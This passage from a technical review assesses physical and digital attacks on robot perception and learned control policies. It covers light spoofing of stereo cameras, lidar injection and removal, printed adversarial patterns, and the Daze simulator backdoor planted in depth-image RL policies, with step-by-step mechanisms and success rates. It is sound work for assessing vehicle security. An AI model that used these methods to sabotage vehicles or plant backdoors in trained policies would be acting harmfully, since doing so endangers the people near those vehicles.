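Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) raised an earlier form of the practicality objection, about self-driving cars, in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They found that the altered images of the time did not disrupt object detection from a moving platform, and suggested that a car would misread an altered stop sign only from a small range of distances. They wrote that the problem might be a curiosity if nobody could make an example that worked under most viewing conditions.

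Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that such examples exist for image classifiers. Their method, expectation over transformation, optimises the average result over many views instead of the result for one image:

maximise over x′: E[ log P(target | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ distance between t(x′) and t(x) ]

x is the object's original colouring and x′ the altered one. Each t turns the colouring into a picture of the object from a random angle and distance, in random light. P is the probability that the classifier gives to the attacker's chosen label, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large changes. The attacker renders a batch of random views, uses their gradients to adjust the colouring so that the average result improves, and repeats with new views.

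Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with colouring designed in this way and photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in 2. It labelled a baseball an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs. The colouring had to be changed more to work across a wider range of views. By the paper's measure, the average change was about 100 times as large for simulated 3D objects as for flat pictures, although the two tests also differed in other ways.

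This largely answers the argument from a moving viewpoint, but only for cameras that record colour. The turtle had an ordinary shape, so a depth camera would have measured an ordinary turtle. To attack a depth policy, the attacker would have to optimise the object's shape. A solid object is also limited to making pixels nearer, because it can't push the wall behind it farther away. In the block example, this limit removes about half of the useful changes and doubles the penalty from 40 to 80.

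Chen, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation*, applied the same idea to simulated robots that search for household objects using a colour-image detector. They used 20 views of a television to design a patch for it. In new views, the detector missed the television 98% of the time, compared with 30% for a patch with a random texture and 19% with no patch. The robot still found the television in 60% of runs, down from 100%. It gets many views during a run and presumably needs to detect the television in only a few of them.

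The average success rate across six kinds of object fell from 95% to 72%. Chen and colleagues say they ran 100 episodes per object, but some of their percentages don't fit that number. For example, 93.75% would fit 15 successes in 16 runs, so these results may be less precise than they look.

### Crude changes that work anyway

An attack can work without changing every pixel in the right direction. Ilyas and colleagues changed a random 20% of the pixel values in each photograph in the direction given by FGSM, and the rest in random directions. With a budget of 0.05, the classifier mislabelled more than 60% of the photographs. In the linear example, the same mixture would shift the output by about 6,554εw, eight times as much as block control. But the attacker still has to change every pixel, and 0.05 is 5 m on the drone's scale.

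*Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* (2019) describes an even cruder method, which adds the same noise to every pixel within a square tile. At some tile sizes, convolutional networks were not robust even to random tiles, so the attacker needed neither weights nor gradients. Sawant and colleagues similarly disabled the older depth-only policy with random square holes. They covered half the image, which would be hard for a physical attacker to do but requires no precision.

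In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied attackers who can't edit the victim's observations and can only move their own bodies. In one simulated game, a humanoid robot tries to run past another. An ordinary opponent stopped the runner in 47% of games, while one trained to exploit that particular runner stopped it in 86% without ever standing up. When Gleave and colleagues hid this opponent's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games, which shows that the opponent's strange posture had been misleading the runner rather than physically blocking it.

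The humanoid opponent's posture was described by 24 numbers, and the four-legged opponent's by 15. The attack was much less successful in a wrestling game between four-legged robots than it was between humanoids. This is consistent with the block calculation, in which more controls make an attack stronger, though the two kinds of robot differ in other ways.

The attack also needed training, since an opponent that moved randomly or not at all won the running game less than 1% of the time. Unlike a box left in an aisle, the trained opponent could respond to the runner at every step, and the runner's policy received joint positions instead of images. The experiment shows that a policy can fail on observations that are physically possible and controlled by very few numbers, but it didn't measure a failure rate for depth images.

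### A sticker on the sensor

Ying and colleagues suggested, but didn't test, a patch on the sensor. This would appeal to an attacker because the patch moves with the camera, which keeps the pattern in the same part of the image, and it needs no calculation during the run.

Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, did test a sticker, on a colour camera. A small opaque dot on a lens is so far out of focus that it appears as a large translucent blur. They modelled its effect on each pixel as:

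new value = (1 − α) · x + α · γ

The original value is x, the dot's colour is γ, and its opacity, α, decreases with distance from the centre. Li and colleagues printed 50 test dots and fitted this model to what the camera recorded. They then used the classifier's weights to optimise the positions and colours of up to ten dots. In real video, the sticker made the classifier give the attacker's chosen label about half of the time.

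The attack fooled this classifier with only 30 choices, two coordinates and a colour for each of ten dots. Such coarse control could not have reproduced Ying and colleagues' perturbation, which has a separate value for every pixel. Li and colleagues note that the optics cannot produce the fine patterns typical of most adversarial attacks.

On a depth camera, the sticker would alter the incoming light and could change the measured distance only indirectly. Even an ideal film that shifted one lens's image sideways by exactly one pixel would cause a stereo camera error that grows with distance. On the RealSense D435, it could add 3 cm at 1 m, 0.3 m at 3 m and 4.4 m at 10 m. A printed dot would blur one of the two images rather than shift it. The blur may leave the match between the images unchanged, spoil it or cause a false one. On a time-of-flight camera, the dot would weaken the returning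 light, but adding 0.3 m to the reading would require a delay of 2 nanoseconds, far more than a thin film can cause.

Chen and colleagues call such lens stickers impractical because attackers typically have no control over the robot's camera. This is reasonable for a drone in flight, but less so for a delivery robot parked on a pavement. However, anyone who can put a sticker on the lens can also cover it completely, which requires no calculation. A sticker could well spoil a depth camera's measurements, but there is no evidence that it could deliver a chosen universal perturbation.

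### How much of the objection stands

Jung and colleagues are right that an attacker outside the vehicle couldn't deliver the published perturbations, which set thousands of pixels separately.

More pixels make a digital attack stronger and leave a coarse one about as strong as before. They are a real obstacle only to an attacker who has to estimate the gradient pixel by pixel, so the argument that they hinder attacks is mostly wrong. The results on photographs also suggest that an attack can tolerate a lot of imprecision.

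If a vehicle's software and camera link are secure, the assessor can therefore set aside per-pixel budgets and instead test false objects, missing objects and holes in the depth image, placed where they would do the most harm. The danger of these larger changes depends on whether an attacker can produce them in the vehicle's own depth sensor and keep them there long enough to cause a crash.

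## Checking what can alter a real depth sensor's readings

The best evidence that an outsider can alter a stereo camera's depth readings comes from *DoubleStar* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2021). The researchers pointed two bright lights at a flying drone from several metres away, and it stopped for an obstacle that wasn't there. They had no access to the drone's software or camera images and didn't need to know which stereo-matching algorithm it used.

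### Two lights and a false match

A stereo camera gets the depth wrong if its matching algorithm pairs images of two different points. Zhou and colleagues caused such false pairs in two ways. The first uses one light that looks brighter to the left lens and another that looks brighter to the right lens. The algorithm matches the dominant bright spot in each image as if both were the same object. The disparity is then too large, so the false object appears much closer than the lights.

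The other way relies on lens flare, the coloured spots that appear when strong light reflects inside a lens. The algorithm can match a flare spot in the left image with one in the right, creating a false surface that is nearer or farther than the lights, depending on which spots it pairs.

The team predicted from the geometry that the false depth for near surfaces would be between about a tenth and a seventh of the distance to the lights. They then tested three arrangements of the lights on a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2, a commercial drone that reports obstacle distances in steps of 0.5 m. The table gives some results for two of the arrangements, with distances in metres.

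| Distance to lights | X-shape: predicted | X-shape: night | X-shape: day | Trapezoid: predicted | Trapezoid: night | Trapezoid: day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5–1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.5 or 1 | 0.5–1 | 0.5–1.5 | 1 | 10.5 | 10–11 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.5–1 | 1–2 | 1 | 12.5 | 5–11 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.5–1 | None | 1 | 12–16 | None |

The X-shape results are close to the prediction at night and somewhat too far by day. The trapezoid results are far from the prediction at 4 m and beyond at night, and at most distances by day. Zhou and colleagues say that most of their measurements match the model, which is true of the X-shape but not of the trapezoid.

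The likely reason is that the trapezoid arrangement produces two competing matches, a near surface from the flare spots and a far one from the direct glare. Flare fades with distance, and in daylight the camera's automatic exposure makes it even fainter, so the depth reading comes from the far match. An attacker trying to fake a wall 1 m ahead could therefore produce one 12 m away.

The third arrangement, the triangle, worked at the longest range but gave the least control over the false depth. With the lights 5 m away at night, for example, the drone reported false depths from 0.5 to 16 m.

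### Range, light and speed

The abstract gives maximum ranges of 15 m at night and 8 m by day. These ranges count any false depth, but the drone reacts only to obstacles closer than 6 m. At 15 m, the only false depth was 16 m. The lights produced false obstacles closer than 6 m at ranges up to 13 m. By day, the results include false depths of 1 to 14 m at a range of 8 m, although a later test in the same paper found a daytime limit of 7 m.

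The daytime tests were run at 4,000 lux. Zhou and colleagues report that the attack can fail in brighter light because the camera captures the background too clearly, and direct sunlight can be 25 times as bright. The lights worked from up to 29 degrees to the side by day and 45 degrees at night. The night limit is outside the camera's 60-degree view, but a light can cause flare without being in the picture. The usable angle generally shrank as the distance grew.

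The drone flew at 1 m/s, 2 to 3 m above the ground. Rain, snow and a 20 mph wind didn't stop the attack, but faster or higher flight could. At 1 m/s, a drone takes 8 seconds to cross the 8 m daytime range. At 5 m/s, the speed of Loquercio and colleagues' forest flights, it would take 1.6 seconds, and the attacker would have to keep the light on the lenses throughout.

Two other cameras were also vulnerable. A ZED gave false depth when attacked from up to 11 m away by day, and a RealSense D415 showed an obstacle at about 0.5 m when the lights were 10 m away. Switching on the RealSense's infrared projector made no difference. Zhou and colleagues overstate this result when they describe it as getting past sensor fusion, because the projector only adds texture for the RealSense's two image sensors to match and provides no independent depth measurement. They expect the attack could fail on a vehicle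 that also has lidar.

A different stereo-matching algorithm may not help much. The team ran three neural networks on images from the real attacks, and all three produced the false surface from the direct glare, though one of them, AANet, removed the flare spots.

### From a braking drone to a misled policy

In one flight mode, the drone braked and hovered while its pilot was still pushing the stick forward. In another, where the drone follows a person and steers around obstacles, it drifted off its path. It also shook from side to side when the false obstacle alternated between left and right. Zhou and colleagues give no success rate for these flights.

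The attack targeted DJI's own obstacle-avoidance system, and nothing in the paper suggests that DJI trained it by reinforcement learning. In braking mode, a simple rule overrides the pilot and stops the drone if there is an obstacle within the safety distance. A learned policy has no such rule, so it might brake, turn or hardly react.

So the effect on a policy is an inference. The error arises in the lenses and the matching, before any controller receives the image, so a policy fed by the same camera would get the same false depth. It is reasonable to expect a policy trained to avoid nearby surfaces to avoid a false one at 0.5 m. How strongly it would react depends partly on how much of the image the false surface fills, and the drone tests can't show this because the team could read only a distance on the pilot's controller.

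Some policies may be easier to attack. Jin and Shimada's quadrotor cuts off depth at 5 m, so false depths of 10.5 m and 16 m both get the same pixel value as open space. The trapezoid's poor control over far depths would not hinder an attacker against that policy.

A false obstacle makes a vehicle stop or turn, and a turn causes a crash only if there is something to hit. Hiding a real obstacle is more dangerous. Zhou and colleagues measured the far depths needed to hide one, but did not make a real drone fly into anything. They demonstrated fine control of the drone's path only in a simulator, where a program wrote the false depths directly into the data. That experiment tests how an autopilot responds to chosen depths, but provides little evidence about whether two lights can produce them.

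Zhang and colleagues' survey cites only one paper on using strong light against camera depth estimation, so everything known about this attack on a flying drone may come from one team and one model of drone. Zhang and colleagues also warn that light attacks on cameras struggle to disguise nearby objects, including those a vehicle is about to hit, because nearby objects fill more of the image and show more detail.

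### Printed patterns

A printed pattern needs no power and doesn't have to follow the vehicle, but it works only on systems that calculate depth from ordinary images. A poster with a repeating pattern can cause errors in a stereo camera because a patch in the left image has several equally good matches in the right, and the algorithm may choose the wrong one.

*DepthVanish* (2025) reports that a pattern of repeated motifs is much more effective at removing the surface it is printed on from the depth image when regular gaps separate the motifs into a grid. The researchers designed the pattern on a public set of driving images. In a test with a RealSense D435i, it disrupted five stereo networks and kept working when rotated or placed at different distances.

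The abstract of *DepthVanish* presents this as an attack on a commercial depth camera. But the five models appear to be neural networks that process the camera's images, so it is unclear whether the camera's built-in matching also failed. Many robots use the built-in depth, and the infrared dots that the camera projects might break up the pattern's repetition. The owner of a D435i could check whether the built-in matching fails in an afternoon, by holding up a repetitive pattern and looking at the depth image. The paper's test also didn't involve a moving vehicle.

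Other patterns target networks that estimate depth from a single colour image. These networks can't measure disparity and rely on visual cues learned in training, so changing an object's appearance can change its estimated distance. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024) covers an entire car in camouflage, because flat patches lose their effect at some angles and distances. Zhang and colleagues rate printed patches against depth estimation as medium for both precision and continuity, the same as strong light. Such camouflage doesn't affect a vehicle that measures distance with lidar or a time-of-flight camera.

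### Structured light and time of flight

The most detailed false surface comes from a test on face-recognition systems rather than robots. *DepthFake* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) attacked systems that use a structured-light camera to tell a real face from a photograph. The researchers projected infrared dots onto a flat photograph, in the positions where the camera's dots would appear on a real face, and the camera reported a nose, eye sockets and cheeks.

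Across 50 people, the false relief passed depth-only checks in 79.4% of attempts and checks that also used the colour image in 59.4%. The attack makes parts of a real surface appear shifted by small, chosen amounts, which is far more precise than anything in *DoubleStar*.

This attack would be hard to repeat on a moving robot. Wu and colleagues worked in a laboratory, close to a fixed camera, with a photograph they could position freely. They also learned the camera's dot pattern from another camera of the same model, and on most such cameras the pattern never changes. If the camera were on a robot driving down a corridor, the false dots would land in different parts of the image in every frame.

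The attack also shouldn't work on active stereo cameras like the D435, even though they project infrared dots too. These cameras measure depth by comparing two images with each other instead of comparing one image with a stored pattern. Extra dots on a wall appear in both images as ordinary texture, so the camera should still measure the wall's true distance.

There seems to be no published case of anyone deliberately feeding false depth to a time-of-flight camera on a robot, and Zhang and colleagues' table of attacks has no entry for these cameras. Ordinary interference is well known. According to *Commodity RGB-D Sensors*, two such cameras can disturb each other, strong sunlight degrades the measurement, and dark materials return too little light and leave holes in the depth image. *VisionSIM* (2026), a simulator of robot sensors, also includes saturation, which happens when a shiny or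 very close object returns more light than a pixel can hold, and motion errors, which occur because a continuous-wave camera needs several exposures for each depth image.

An attacker could exploit all of these crudely. A bright lamp could saturate pixels, and a matt black panel could leave a hole in the depth image where there is a solid surface. Such attacks make depth readings missing or noisy, but the attacker can't choose the false distance.

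To choose the false distance, an attacker would need light that varies at the same frequency as the camera's own. At 20 MHz, two independent clocks that differ by one part in a million drift apart by 20 cycles a second. Each cycle corresponds to 7.5 m of depth, so the false distance would run through the camera's whole range 20 times a second. This drift is a reason to expect noise from an unsynchronised source, but it doesn't prove that a controlled attack is impossible.

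### Lidar: adding and removing points

Lidar has had much more attention, because self-driving cars use it. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) explains that a basic lidar can't distinguish the echo of its own pulse from any other light that arrives while its detector is active. An attacker can add a false point by sending a pulse at the right moment, or remove real points by sending so many pulses that the lidar can't pick out the real echoes.

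Creating a false surface in a lidar's readings requires knowing where the lidar is pointing at each instant, so the random pulse timing of many newer lidars largely prevents it. Removing a real surface doesn't require that timing, so it remains the greater threat to newer sensors.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, tested both attacks on a car driving at up to 60 km/h, starting from about 110 m away. In the removal tests, they counted how often detection software missed a pedestrian standing beside the lane. They used two lidars. One, the Hesai AT128, marks its pulses to recognise its own echoes (pulse fingerprinting), and attacking it required a modified method. The table compares the misses at 60 km/h with those in runs without an attack.

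| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon: no attack | Livox Horizon: attack | Hesai AT128: no attack | Hesai AT128: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

The Livox results are strong. The Hesai results are weaker than they look from the headline success rates, because the software missed the pedestrian about half the time even without the attack. Between 20 and 30 m, the attack made no difference. Within 10 m, the software did better under attack than without it, so either the figures are very noisy or the attack was failing at that range.

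Most depth-image policies have no object detector, so the share of points removed is more relevant than the detection rate. On the Livox, the attack removed 97% of the pedestrian's points at 20–30 m and 87% within 10 m. The 13% left within 10 m might be enough for a policy to turn the vehicle away, particularly if the vehicle's software fills gaps from neighbouring points, as Hickling and colleagues' software did.

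It is less clear what replaces the missing points. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC* describes them as lost, while *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes a point cloud with completely random distances. A policy could easily respond differently to a hole than to random points, some of them very close to the sensor. According to the 2026 paper, none of the protections in current lidars is enough to prevent serious failures.

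In the injection test, Sato and colleagues used an older type of lidar with a predictable scan. At 60 km/h, the false wall averaged 1,016 points across 10.4 degrees when it was 20 to 30 m away, but only 410 points across 4.7 degrees within 10 m. These angles correspond to widths of about 4.6 m at 25 m and 0.4 m at 5 m. Because the false wall shrinks as the vehicle approaches, it is much less useful against a small robot that reacts only to things within 5 m.

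None of the 60 km/h tests used the attacked lidar to steer the car. To test the attack's effect on driving, the team used a vehicle with the older type of lidar, controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system. At 5 km/h, the vehicle stopped 7 m short of an inflatable car without the attack but drove into it during the attack. At 15 km/h, it stopped for a false wall and stayed there as long as the attack lasted. Autoware found obstacles by grouping points that were close together, without a neural network, so these results don't depend on a weakness in a trained model.

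Electromagnetic interference can remove points too, as lasers can. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) used it to hide objects from a lidar on a car moving at less than 10 km/h. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time and needed less careful aiming than a laser, but the attacker had to stay within 4 m of the sensor.

### False walls that move the robot on its map

Many robots also locate themselves by aligning each new lidar scan with earlier scans or with a map. A false wall can spoil that alignment. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports position errors of more than 4.2 m on ground vehicles with each of three localisation programs.

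That method worked best in places with few distinct features. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extended it to cluttered places by choosing the wall's shape and moving it steadily toward or away from the sensor. In simulation, the position error reached 3 m in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for a stationary curved wall. In an indoor test with a real lidar, the attack succeeded in almost 100% of runs, but the 100 runs reprocessed recorded data with different random settings and were not separate drives. The attack needs a lidar with a known scan pattern.

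This attack could corrupt two inputs to a depth-image policy at once. If the depth image comes from the lidar, the false wall appears in it, and the position error changes the distance and bearing to the goal, as in Jung and colleagues' GPS attack. A 3 m sideways error changes the goal's bearing by about 9 degrees when the goal is 20 m away and by 31 degrees when it is 5 m away. An indoor robot that doesn't use GPS may still be vulnerable to this kind of attack through its lidar.

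### Using these results for one vehicle

The table below sorts the main results by sensor.

| Sensor | Source | Effect on surfaces | Control | Vehicle moving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereo camera | Zhou and colleagues | Creates a near surface or replaces a real one with a far one | Coarse; near depths were the most predictable | Yes, a drone at 1 m/s |
| Stereo images read by a neural network | *DepthVanish* | Removes or distorts the printed surface | Fixed when printed | No |
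| Structured-light camera | Wu and colleagues | Shifts parts of a flat surface | Fine | No |
| Lidar with a predictable scan | Sato and colleagues | Creates a wall | Chosen position; fewer points when close | Yes; it stopped a self-driving vehicle at 15 km/h |
| Lidar, including newer models | Sato and colleagues | Removes an object | Chosen direction; patchy when close | Yes; it caused a collision at 5 km/h |
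| Lidar near an electromagnetic source | *PhantomLiDAR* | Removes an object | Coarse | Yes, below 10 km/h |
| Lidar used for localisation | Nagata and colleagues | Creates a moving wall and shifts the robot's estimated position | Chosen shape and distance | On recorded data only |

An assessor can turn the row for the vehicle's own sensor into a simulator test. For a stereo camera, the assessor would add a false surface at 0.5 to 2 m in part of the image, then replace a real obstacle's depth readings with values of 10 to 16 m. For lidar, the assessor would delete 87% to 100% of an obstacle's points, once leaving the gaps empty and once filling them with random distances. The false depth should flicker in some runs, because a light source outside a moving vehicle is unlikely to hit the sensor in every frame. Each test should continue until the vehicle crashes, stops or reaches its goal.

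## Checking what has worked on robots run by learned policies

The driving and flight tests of sensor attacks apparently didn't involve any policy trained by reinforcement learning. In the closest published test, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (*Beware Untrusted Simulators*, 2026) made two real robots misbehave by hanging a piece of foam in front of a depth camera. Both robots ran reinforcement-learning policies that take depth images, but the attack relied on a backdoor the researchers had planted during training.

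### A backdoor in two depth-image policies

Rathbun and colleagues trained the policies with PPO in the physics simulator PyBullet. Each policy receives a stack of eight depth images, 84 × 84 pixels each, and outputs two speeds. In the first task, Intersection, a small wheeled robot, the Turtlebot2, has to wait for another robot to clear a crossing before driving through. In the second, Waiter, a larger Fetch robot carries a ball on a plate to a table 3 m away.

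The attacker in this scenario publishes a simulator that other people use for training. They control the images it returns and the way it carries out commands, but they can't see or change the reward, which the victim's own code may calculate. The attack, Daze, works as follows:

1. At about 1% of steps, the simulator adds the trigger, a plus-shaped object, to the depth images.
2. If the policy responds with roughly the command that the attacker wants, the simulator doesn't carry it out. It returns the clean images and training continues as if the trigger had never appeared.
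3. If the policy responds with anything else, the simulator replaces its next few commands with random ones. The number of random steps is eight times the error, rounded up, where the error is the larger of the two differences between the policy's speeds and the attacker's.

For example, suppose the attacker wants full speed on both wheels, [1, 1], and the policy returns [0.5, 0.2]. The error is 0.8, so the robot moves at random for 7 steps (8 × 0.8 = 6.4, rounded up). Random driving earns a poor reward in almost any task, so the policy learns to output the attacker's action when the trigger appears. It also learns its real task because the simulator behaves normally the rest of the time.

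The planted command was full speed ahead for the Turtlebot and full speed with a hard left turn for the Fetch. In simulation, the policies responded to the trigger with the planted command 92.3% of the time in Intersection and 93.2% in Waiter, averaged over five training runs. A response counted if both speeds were within 0.2 of the planted ones, whether or not the robot crashed. Without the trigger, the tampered policies' average reward was 5% lower than an untampered policy's in Intersection and 11% lower in Waiter. An owner could easily miss these differences because the tampered policies' rewards varied by more than that between training runs.

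For the hardware test, Rathbun and colleagues cut a plus sign out of foam and hung it from the ceiling as the trigger. With the trigger in view, the Turtlebot accelerated, hardly turned and hit the other robot. In one video, it had already begun to stop when the trigger came into view. The Fetch spun left into a wall and dropped the ball.

The hardware evidence consists of these videos and, for each task, plots of the speeds recorded in two runs with and without the trigger. Neither the main text nor the appendix gives a success rate or number of trials for the real robots. The 92.3% and 93.2% figures apply only to the simulator.

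The plots show the same tampered policy with and without the foam plus. A run with a foam square, or with an untampered policy, would have shown whether the robots were reacting to the plus or to any unfamiliar object in front of the camera. Still, both robots carried out the planted commands, which would be unlikely if the backdoor had played no part. The test areas were unusually tidy, with flat walls all round to keep background objects out of the images. In a cluttered warehouse, the policy might miss the trigger or react to something that resembles it.

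### Why a backdoor needs less precision

In a backdoor attack, the attacker picks a trigger and then trains the policy to react to it, instead of searching for a change that misleads a clean policy. Rathbun and colleagues picked a solid object that a depth camera measures correctly, so they didn't have to fool the sensor. They varied the trigger's position, size and depth values slightly during training so that the policy would react to a hand-cut piece of foam in roughly the right place. Once the robot is running, the attacker doesn't need the policy's weights, live images or any calculation.

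In exchange, the attacker has to reach the training process, although Daze needs only the simulator.

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, measured how much it helps to vary the trigger. They used a TurtleBot3 whose policy receives colour images and 36 lidar distances. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor, and the planted behaviours were turning left, turning right, driving straight on and stopping. On the real robot, the attack succeeded in 83.5% of trials for a policy trained with PPO and 76.3% for one trained with TRPO, a related algorithm. Without the patch, the backdoored PPO policy reached its goal 89.1% of the time, compared with 91.1% for a clean policy.

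The success rate fell from 83.5% to 43.4% when the policy trained on one fixed patch instead of a range of generated ones, and to 56.7% when the researchers left out random changes to the patch's size, brightness and visibility. They don't give the number of trials, so the precision of these rates is unknown.

The lidar readings were correct throughout, yet one of the planted behaviours drove the robot into an obstacle. Adding a second sensor that gives correct readings is therefore not enough if the same network reads both, because training can make the network ignore one of them whenever the trigger appears.

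The attack by Huang, Ye and colleagues requires control of the training code, because it runs extra training updates that push the policy toward the planted command. Their paper, however, describes an attacker who can only add patches to a small share of the training data. The flat patch would not work against a depth-image policy, since a depth camera would measure it as floor.

Both teams also tested SleeperNets, an older backdoor method. In Rathbun and colleagues' simulated Intersection task, the trigger controlled the policy's action 99.8% of the time, but on Huang, Ye and colleagues' real robot the attack succeeded in only 21.3% of trials. The gap is a good reason not to assume that a simulated success rate will hold on a robot, though it isn't purely the effect of moving to hardware, because the tasks, inputs and versions of the method also differed.

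### Digital attacks on clean policies

Two teams have misled clean policies on moving robots by changing numbers inside the software. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked a ROSMASTER R2, a small wheeled robot, as it drove around an indoor track (*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*). They had trained its policy on the robot itself with PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that limits how often the robot breaks a safety rule, here a speed limit.

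A separate network compresses each camera image into 128 numbers. The policy takes these numbers and the robot's forward speed and yaw rate as inputs, and outputs throttle and steering. The attack changes each of the policy's 130 inputs by up to 0.1 and does not alter the image pixels.

The attacker has neither the policy's weights nor any way to try out inputs on it. They start from recordings of safe driving and build three models of their own:

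- a dynamics model, f, which predicts the next observation from the current one and a command
- a score, c, which is high for observations unlike those in the recordings
- a substitute policy, π′, which learns the same task

At each step, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that maximises:

c( f( oₜ, π′(oₜ + δ) ) )

The attacker works out what command the substitute policy would give in response to a perturbed observation, predicts where that command would take the robot, and favours perturbations that lead away from safe driving. The real policy then receives the perturbed observation. The attack works only if the real policy makes much the same mistakes as the substitute.

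Each test was a segment of up to 300 steps, and the table shows how many segments ended with the robot off the track.

| Change to the 130 numbers, up to 0.1 each | Segments ending off the track |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Random | 0 of 5 |
| Two simpler attacks, calculated on the substitute | 10 of 25 |
| Fan and colleagues' attack, calculated on the substitute | 17 of 19 |
| Fan and colleagues' attack, calculated on the real policy | 5 of 5 |

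Unlike the simulated attacks on depth images, this test compared calculated perturbations with random noise. It included only five random runs, but a second comparison with twice the budget gave an even clearer result. The calculated perturbations forced the robot off the track in all nine segments, while random ones did so in none.

The perturbations were also small compared with normal variation. Fan and colleagues' baseline for their dynamics model predicted that each observation would repeat the last one, and its mean squared error was 0.74. If that error is in the same units as the attacker's budget, each number in the observation typically changes by about 0.86 (√0.74) from one step to the next, more than eight times the largest change the attacker could make.

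However, there may be no scene that would make the camera and compression network produce the perturbed numbers. Fan and colleagues assume the attacker has access to the robot's software, and they don't try to fool the camera. The result is most relevant to depth policies like Jin and Shimada's, in which a frozen image-reading network passes its output to the rest of the policy. An attacker who could alter that output could try the same method.

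Keeping the weights secret may not protect such a vehicle. In Fan and colleagues' simulations, recordings of a different policy for the same task worked about as well as recordings of the target. An attacker may therefore get most of what they need from driving logs published by the operator or a competitor. They would still need somewhere to run trials of the task, because the score and the substitute require them.

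In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026) steered an iRobot Create 3 to places the attacker chose. The robot used a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it into a short series of movements. The policy had learned from demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, and its inputs were colour images and the robot's position.

The researchers used the policy's weights to prepare four patches, one each for forward, backward, left and right. Each patch was a universal perturbation confined to a quarter of the image. During a run, a human operator watched the robot and held down a key to insert the matching patch into the camera stream.

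In tests on separate images, individual patches shifted the real robot's planned movement in the intended direction between 74.5% and 97.3% of the time, depending on how the policy generated its movements. Four operators still brought the robot to the attacker's target in all 40 trials. When a patch sent the robot the wrong way, the operator could correct the error with the next one. Closed-loop control usually helps a vehicle recover from an attack, but it also helps an attacker who can watch the vehicle and respond.

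In the attack by Yin and colleagues, each pixel in a patch could change by up to 64/255 of its range. On a depth image with a maximum depth of 5 m, that would shift the depth by up to about 1.25 m over a quarter of the view. They inserted the patches digitally and left physical patches to future work.

### Printed objects and clean networks

In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) misled a clean PPO policy without changing its software. The policy uses a camera on a robot arm's wrist to move the arm toward a particular object, such as a soup can. The attack uses a second object with a printed pattern that draws the arm toward that object.

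Lee and colleagues designed the pattern using expectation over transformation, the method Athalye and colleagues used for their printed turtle. They adjusted the pattern so that the policy's commands pointed the arm at the object and moved the arm closer to it. They started with distant views, in which only large features are visible, and then used close ones.

Drawing the arm toward the object was essential to the attack. A pattern designed only to change the policy's commands made the arm miss its goal in 15% of simulated episodes, compared with 82% for the full method. With the weaker pattern, the object drifted out of view and the policy recovered. A vehicle could recover in the same way after turning away from an object beside its route.

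The hardware test used a Fetch robot's arm and two printed objects, a cube and a cylinder, in two settings. Each combination of object and setting had 30 trials, covering five starting positions of the arm and six placements of the objects. The arm failed to reach its goal in 82 of the 120 trials (68%), and in 71 of those it went to the printed object instead. Failure rates for the four combinations ranged from 60% to 77%, below the 81% to 85% in simulation.

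Lee and colleagues don't report how often the real arm fails with an ordinary cube or cylinder in the same places. Some of the 82 failures might therefore have happened without the printed object. The 71 times the arm moved to the printed object are harder to explain that way.

The wrist camera was a RealSense D435i, which can also measure depth. But the attack works through the printed colours, so, like the turtle, it would not affect a depth policy. No hardware test in this group uses an object's shape to mislead a clean policy.

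*FlyTrap*, by Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), made real drones crash, but the drones were using camera tracking to follow a person, not running reinforcement-learning policies. In a typical tracking system, a neural network draws a box around the person in the camera image, and a simple rule moves the drone forward if the box shrinks. The attacker opens an umbrella with a printed pattern. The network's box shrinks to a small part of the pattern, and the drone flies closer to restore the box's original size.

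The researchers first tested four tracking networks whose weights they had. For safety, a person carried the drone along the ground, starting at seven distances from 6 to 12 m and moving it forward until the box was back to its original size. Patterns designed to keep working as the drone approached brought it within 0.5 m every time on the two networks tested with them. Patterns without that feature did not do so on any of the four networks.

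The paper also reports that every network brought the drone within 9 m, the range of a net gun, in 100% of tests. This is less impressive because some tests began within 9 m. Because the drone was carried, the tests also left out its momentum and any delay in its controls.

Xie and colleagues then flew three commercial drones, ten times each, without knowing how their tracking worked. A DJI Mini 4 Pro that started 12 m away never crashed, but it came within 9 m in six flights and within 6 m in three. They chose 6 m as the range for a light-based attack like *DoubleStar*. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, which are lighter and follow at about 2 m, crashed in six and eight flights respectively. Six crashes in ten flights are consistent with a true crash rate from about 26% to 88%.

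Only one of the umbrellas fooled the commercial drones, which suggests that not just any printed umbrella will work. The successful pattern looks like a standing person and may have worked mainly as a picture of a smaller person. If so, it needed little of the precision of a pixel attack. A drone that measured its distance to the umbrella with a depth camera, instead of inferring it from the size of a bounding box, would have the information it needed to stop.

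### The missing test

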